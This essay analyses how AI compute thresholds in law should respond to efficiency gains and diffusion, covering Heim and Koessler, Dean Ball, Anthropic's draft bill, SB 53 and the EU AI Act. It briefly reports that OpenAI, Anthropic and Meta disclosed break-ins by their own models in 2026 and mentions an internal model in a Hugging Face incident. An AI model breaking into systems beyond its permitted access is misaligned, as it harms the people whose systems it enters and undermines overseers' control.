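When training methods improve, regulators have a reason to lower a compute threshold and a reason to raise it, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes as a regulatory dilemma. If a capability that took 10^26 operations now takes 10^25, the threshold has to fall tenfold to keep covering it. But many more companies can afford 10^25 operations, including startups with no compliance staff, and the regulator would have to oversee them all. A higher threshold would exempt these companies, but they could then build models with that capability unobserved.

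Cheaper hardware adds to the problem by letting more companies train models above a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, using a price they call optimistic. If performance per dollar keeps doubling about every two years, the cost will fall below $2 million by late 2028. Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028.

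A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency doesn't always justify a tenfold cut in a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall to keep covering a given level of risk. The threshold could fall more slowly if, for example, software companies get better at fixing flaws before attackers find them, because a model with the same hacking skill would then do less damage. Regulators may also learn that models they worried about are fairly harmless, which would be a reason to raise the threshold.

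### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute predicts a model's loss, loss predicts its capabilities, and capabilities predict its risk, but each prediction is imprecise. They therefore want to use thresholds only to identify models that deserve a closer look. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. The regulator could require some precautions from the start, such as protecting the model's weights from theft, as long as the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

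The US Environmental Protection Agency works in a similar way. It first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

Heim and Koessler say that, in general, crude measures should trigger cheap and reversible duties, and stricter duties call for a higher threshold. This is a good argument for a low threshold with light duties. Testing a harmless model takes the developer some time and money, but if the threshold misses a dangerous model, nobody is obliged to examine it.

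Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asks whether a model's risk changes at any particular amount of compute and warns that thresholds may soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that this criticism lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. Their reply addresses the question about risk better than the warning about obsolescence. A threshold used as a filter doesn't require a sharp jump in risk at that point, but it does have to keep selecting the right models.

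Part of Heim and Koessler's analysis is now outdated. They advised regulators to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to total compute, and they doubted that post-training could let a model skip generations of scaling. Reasoning models appeared a few months later, and Epoch AI estimates that the new training techniques cut the pre-training compute needed roughly tenfold. But Heim and Koessler had also suggested setting thresholds about ten times lower as a buffer against such improvements. A legislature that followed this suggestion would have chosen a threshold of 10^25 instead of 10^26, which would have covered GPT-5 if Epoch AI's estimate of its compute is right.

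### Lowering or raising the number

The policy analyst Dean Ball argued in 2024 that moving thresholds in either direction doesn't work. His Hyperdimensional essay, *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, starts from the fact that compute is a cost. American law regulates banks more strictly as they grow, but banks mostly want to grow anyway. AI developers, by contrast, already want to use less compute for the same result, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

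Ball thought a threshold that rose with the frontier would cover only the largest companies, which already tested their models, and miss smaller ones that soon reached the same capabilities with less compute. A threshold that stayed at 10^26 would eventually cover much of the industry. He would have kept, at most, reporting requirements, and otherwise relied on existing law and voluntary testing standards.

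Anthropic's disclosure that some of its frontier models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train supports Ball's point about incentives. His prediction that a fixed threshold would cover much of the industry has not come true so far. His confidence in the largest companies looks less justified after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed break-ins by their own models.

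Further efficiency gains would cancel a tenfold cut in the threshold in about two years at 3× a year, or one year at 10×. The lower threshold would also cover smaller developers unless the law exempts them, and an exemption is riskier the faster methods spread. Suppose the leader can now train a model with some dangerous capability using 10^25 operations, and efficiency improves 3× a year. If methods take two years to reach small developers, those developers now need 9 × 10^25 operations, or about $63 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. If methods take three months, they need 1.3 × 10^25, or about $9 million, which far more companies can raise.

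In 2024, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* suggested setting a threshold between GPT-4's compute and what people expected GPT-5 to use. If tests of the models above it found nothing dangerous, the regulator could raise it and wait for the next generation. This would keep the number of covered companies small, but it relies on each generation using much more compute than the last. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, GPT-5 used only about three times as much as GPT-4, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed it. Fast diffusion makes a rising threshold riskier, because smaller developers would reach each dangerous capability soon after the leaders, when the threshold had already risen too high to cover them.

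### The dispute over 10^25

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* proposed a lower threshold limited to large companies. The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* estimates that this would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta.

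Anthropic then turned the framework into a draft bill and circulated it in Congress. Politico published a leaked copy on October 16. The next day David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He said some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on November 30 he argued that the 10^25 threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOPs of leading models, and that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones.

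Sacks is right that 10^25 operations no longer marks the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B is above it, and a startup can afford a training run of that size. But his factor of 100 is too large for at least some frontier models. Anthropic says some of its own took less than 10^26 operations, so the gap for those models would be less than tenfold.

One reply to Sacks's objection is that the framework's size test exempts startups. A company with $50 million in AI revenue and a $100 million research budget would have no obligations under the framework, however much compute it used. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the draft bill "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). This suggests that the bill has a size test too. If it does, the objection applies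 more to the EU AI Act than to Anthropic's bill, because the EU applies its 10^25 threshold regardless of company size.

"Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, but Sacks has a better case about mid-sized companies. The framework adjusts the $500 million figure for inflation but not for the growth of the AI industry, so more companies will pass it each year. A software company that earns $600 million from AI products built on someone else's open-weight model might also be covered, depending on whether the original developer's compute counts.

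Other critics thought the draft was too weak, and the compute threshold was not their main concern. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators to assess companies' models for catastrophic risk. Hashim objects that Anthropic's draft sets no standards for those evaluators and makes a dangerous model harder to block. The article does not mention any difference in which developers the two bills cover.

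The draft's compute threshold determines which developers have duties, and a separate harm threshold determines when the government can act against a model. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it threatened harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic.

Both bills would also override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois. The scope Congress chose would therefore replace the states' 10^26 threshold, and the states could not correct the federal scope if it proved wrong. In its framework, Anthropic recommends that an agency review the criteria at least once a year. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, Anthropic also said that regulators should be able to update the rules. Hashim calls the leaked draft "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce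 Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

### Indexing to efficiency

Instead of waiting for someone to change the number, a law could include a formula that changes it automatically. To follow a fixed capability, the threshold would fall as efficiency rises:

T = T_0 / g^t

T_0 is the starting threshold, g is the yearly efficiency multiplier and t is the number of years since the law took effect. The difficulty is choosing g. Anson Ho's best guess is 10×, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. A threshold that starts at 10^26 would then move as follows:

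| Years after the start | If g is 2 | If g is 10 | If g is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 10^23 | 8 × 10^20 |

The uncertainty compounds, so the highest and lowest thresholds differ by a factor of 25 after one year and more than 15,000 after three. A gaming GPU that sustains 10^14 operations per second could perform 8 × 10^20 operations in about three months, so the law could cover hobbyists. To keep the threshold within a factor of three of the right value after two years, a regulator would need to know the yearly rate to within a factor of about 1.7, and no published estimate for current models is that precise.

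Lowering the threshold too quickly or too slowly does damage. If the threshold falls 10× a year but the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls only 3× a year, after two years the threshold is 10^24 FLOP while the capability still takes 1.1 × 10^25, so the law covers many models that are far too weak to have it. If the rates are reversed, developers can train a model with the capability using less than a tenth of the threshold compute.

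Instead of projecting a rate, a regulator could choose a reference capability and set the threshold each year at the least compute any developer had needed to reach it. Errors would then not compound, because a bad measurement one year would not carry over to the next. But developers would have to report their compute, and the regulator would have to decide whether to count the teacher model's compute in a distilled model's total. The regulator would also have to replace its tests of the capability whenever developers learned to train for them.

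When more efficient methods spread slowly, a threshold based on the most efficient developer also catches followers with weaker models. If efficiency improves 10× a year, a follower using year-old methods needs ten times as much compute as the threshold to reach the capability the law is aimed at. Faster spread reduces this gap, so most developers just above the threshold have roughly that capability.

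Effective compute raises the same measurement problem, and Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using it for now. Outsiders would need confidential information to check a company's figure, and publishing the figure could reveal the company's algorithmic progress to competitors. They think a standard basket of benchmarks might one day make effective compute the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. Until then, they see it mainly as a way for companies to decide when to pause training and test a model.

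### Indexing to the frontier

A threshold could instead be set relative to the largest training run. Heim and Koessler give the example of one order of magnitude below the current highest-compute model. This threshold would rise as leading developers used more compute, so the number of covered models would stay manageable. In Epoch AI's median projection, it would cover only 11 of the models released in 2030.

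This method needs no estimate of efficiency, but it depends heavily on a single model. LifeArchitect.ai estimates that GPT-4.5 took 4 × 10^27 operations, which would put the threshold at 4 × 10^26, well above GPT-5's training compute. Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 would put the threshold at 6.4 × 10^24, low enough to include DeepSeek V4 Pro. A regulator could get the true figure from OpenAI in confidence. Even then, one company that trained a huge and inefficient model would raise the threshold for everyone else, possibly exempting a rival with a better model.

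A frontier index, which raises the compute threshold as the largest training runs grow, is more accurate when efficiency advances spread quickly, because developers then have similar methods and the largest runs generally produce the best models. When advances spread slowly, a leading developer with more efficient methods can stay below the threshold. In both cases, the index stops covering older capabilities as the threshold rises, so it suits a law meant to monitor new risks but not one meant to control a particular weapon-building skill.

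### Testing capabilities directly

If compute is only a stand-in for capability, a law could set its threshold by capability instead. A model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon would then fall under the rules whether it took 10^23 or 10^27 operations to train. Such a threshold would not need to move as methods improved or spread, because it would apply to what the model can do.

A regulator that relied on capability tests would have to decide who must run them. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would crush startups and waste effort on thousands of models that obviously pose no such risk. The regulator could exempt most of them, but would need some simpler measure to choose which, and compute is the measure used for that now.

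Tests also come late, because a developer can run them only after training has begun. Heim and Koessler add that companies can choose favorable tests, and in 2024 they described testing for dangerous capabilities as an especially new field. Anthropic concedes that there is still no mature system of independent evaluation, but suggests in its framework that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

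SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53, combined a compute threshold with a performance test. *Thoughts on SB 1047* explains that the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that its developer expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. A developer could then claim an exemption by showing that its model couldn't cause massive harm. The performance test would have covered a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations using much better methods, which SB 53 doesn't cover.

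But companies would have had to compare their models with one that might not exist. As of July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations. A company that preferred not to be covered could have overestimated how well such a model would perform. A list of named reference models and their scores would have been easier to apply.

### Regulating companies instead of models

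Ball later developed an alternative with Ketan Ramakrishnan in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2025). They want the rules to apply to companies based on characteristics such as total yearly spending on AI research or on compute. The rules would focus on how a company develops and manages its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep rules for particular models or uses but rely on them less.

A spending test is much harder to avoid by training more efficiently. A company that finds a way to train its best model with a tenth of the compute usually uses the freed compute for more experiments or a bigger model, so its yearly total stays high. Yearly compute also includes synthetic data, teacher models and failed runs, which removes most arguments about what counts toward a particular model. Because the duties apply to the company, they can also cover a model it uses only internally, such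 as the unreleased one in the Hugging Face incident.

The weakness of a spending threshold is that it can miss small companies with capable models. Such companies are rare when methods spread slowly but more common when they spread quickly, because a company can then follow a published recipe without paying for the research behind it. DeepSeek's final training runs for V3 and R1 cost less than $6 million, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A spending threshold high enough to exempt American startups could therefore miss several of the leading open-weight developers.

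Revenue is a worse measure than spending, since a laboratory can train a frontier model before it has sold anything. The number of users is even worse for catastrophic risks, because a hacking model can do enormous damage with a dozen users. A draft statute by Ball includes a trigger of 25 million American users a month, averaged over a year and added up across affiliated companies, which makes sense for harms that grow with popularity.

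### Combining tests

Most laws and proposals combine several measures, and which developers they cover depends on whether a developer has to meet all of them or just one. The table applies four rules to invented developers. The spending test uses $1 billion a year, the figure from Anthropic's proposal.

| Developer | SB 53 | Anthropic's proposal | EU AI Act | Spending test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
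| Large company: 9 × 10^25 operations, $20 billion AI revenue, $10 billion research budget | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| New laboratory: 2 × 10^26 operations, no revenue, $2 billion research budget | Lighter duties | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Startup: 2 × 10^25 operations, $50 million AI revenue, $100 million research budget | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, but can contest it | Not covered |
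| Efficient follower: 8 × 10^24 operations, $50 million AI revenue, $200 million research budget | Not covered | Not covered | Only if the Commission designates its model | Not covered |

SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers that exceed both its compute threshold and its revenue threshold. Falling below either one exempts a developer from those duties, so efficiency gains that reduce training compute exempt companies one after another. Anthropic's proposal has the same structure but a lower compute threshold, so large developers would remain covered for longer. It also lets developers qualify through research spending instead of revenue, which would cover new laboratories with little revenue.

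Anthropic describes the scope in two slightly different ways. *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the rules should apply only to models above 10^25 operations from companies of the required size. The framework instead uses the size and compute criteria to determine which developers are covered, and a covered developer's twice-yearly risk reports must include every model it offers to outsiders. The framework's version handles efficiency gains better, because a company that had trained one model above 10^25 operations couldn't leave out another that was equally dangerous but trained with less compute.

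The AI Act is the only one of the four that can cover the efficient follower. Training compute is one of several criteria the Commission considers when it designates a model, and the model doesn't have to exceed 10^25 FLOP. But someone has to notice the model first. When methods spread slowly, there are few candidates and the Commission can find most of them by following benchmarks, but when methods spread fast there may be dozens, many of them outside Europe.

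### The EU's power to change its threshold

The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure without new legislation. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires it to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission adopts delegated acts itself, and they take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. California's Department of Technology, by contrast, can only recommend a change to the legislature. Biden's executive order, since revoked, required the Secretary of Commerce to update its thresholds regularly.

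The Commission does not appear to have used the power, and the threshold is still 10^25. The Commission has at least gathered evidence through *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for its Joint Research Centre that Heim co-authored.

Article 51(3) leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall. The "algorithmic improvements" it mentions would justify lowering the threshold if the aim were to track a fixed level of capability. But Heim and Koessler read the Act as concerned with whichever models are at the frontier at the time. On that reading, the growth of the largest training runs since 2023 would justify raising it. The article also mentions "increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler suspect this reflects a misunderstanding, since cheaper computation changes how many developers can pass the threshold but not what a model above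 it can do.

The Commission may have less need to hurry than California, because it can designate models below the threshold and providers can contest the status of models above it. Frequent use of these exceptions would be a sign that the threshold was wrong.

### The options compared

| Option | What it catches | Whom it burdens | How early it applies | How often it needs revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
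| Lower threshold, large developers only | Most frontier models; misses efficient small developers | A handful of large companies | Before training | Every one to two years at 3× to 10× a year |
| Higher threshold | Only the largest runs; misses efficient frontier models | Very few companies | Before training | After each generation of tests |
| Threshold indexed to efficiency | A fixed capability, if the measurement is right | More and smaller developers each year | Before training, once the regulator publishes the number | Yearly measurement |
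| Threshold indexed to the largest run | The largest runs of the day; drops older capabilities | A fairly steady number of leading developers | Before training, if the regulator knows the largest run | The number moves by itself; the ratio needs occasional review |
| Capability tests for every model | Dangerous models of any size, if the tests work | Every developer, including startups | During or after training | Whenever tests become too easy or developers train for them |
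| Company spending on research or compute | Everything large developers build, including internal models | Large companies | Before training, from yearly accounts | Occasionally, as the industry grows |
| Number of users | Widely used models | Popular services | After release | Occasionally |
| Compute and revenue together (SB 53's heavier duties) | Large runs by established companies | Large companies | Before training | As often as the compute threshold alone |
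| Compute threshold plus designation (EU) | Large runs, and smaller models that the regulator notices | Developers above the threshold, some of them small | Before training; later for designated models | Less often, because designation can cover some gaps |
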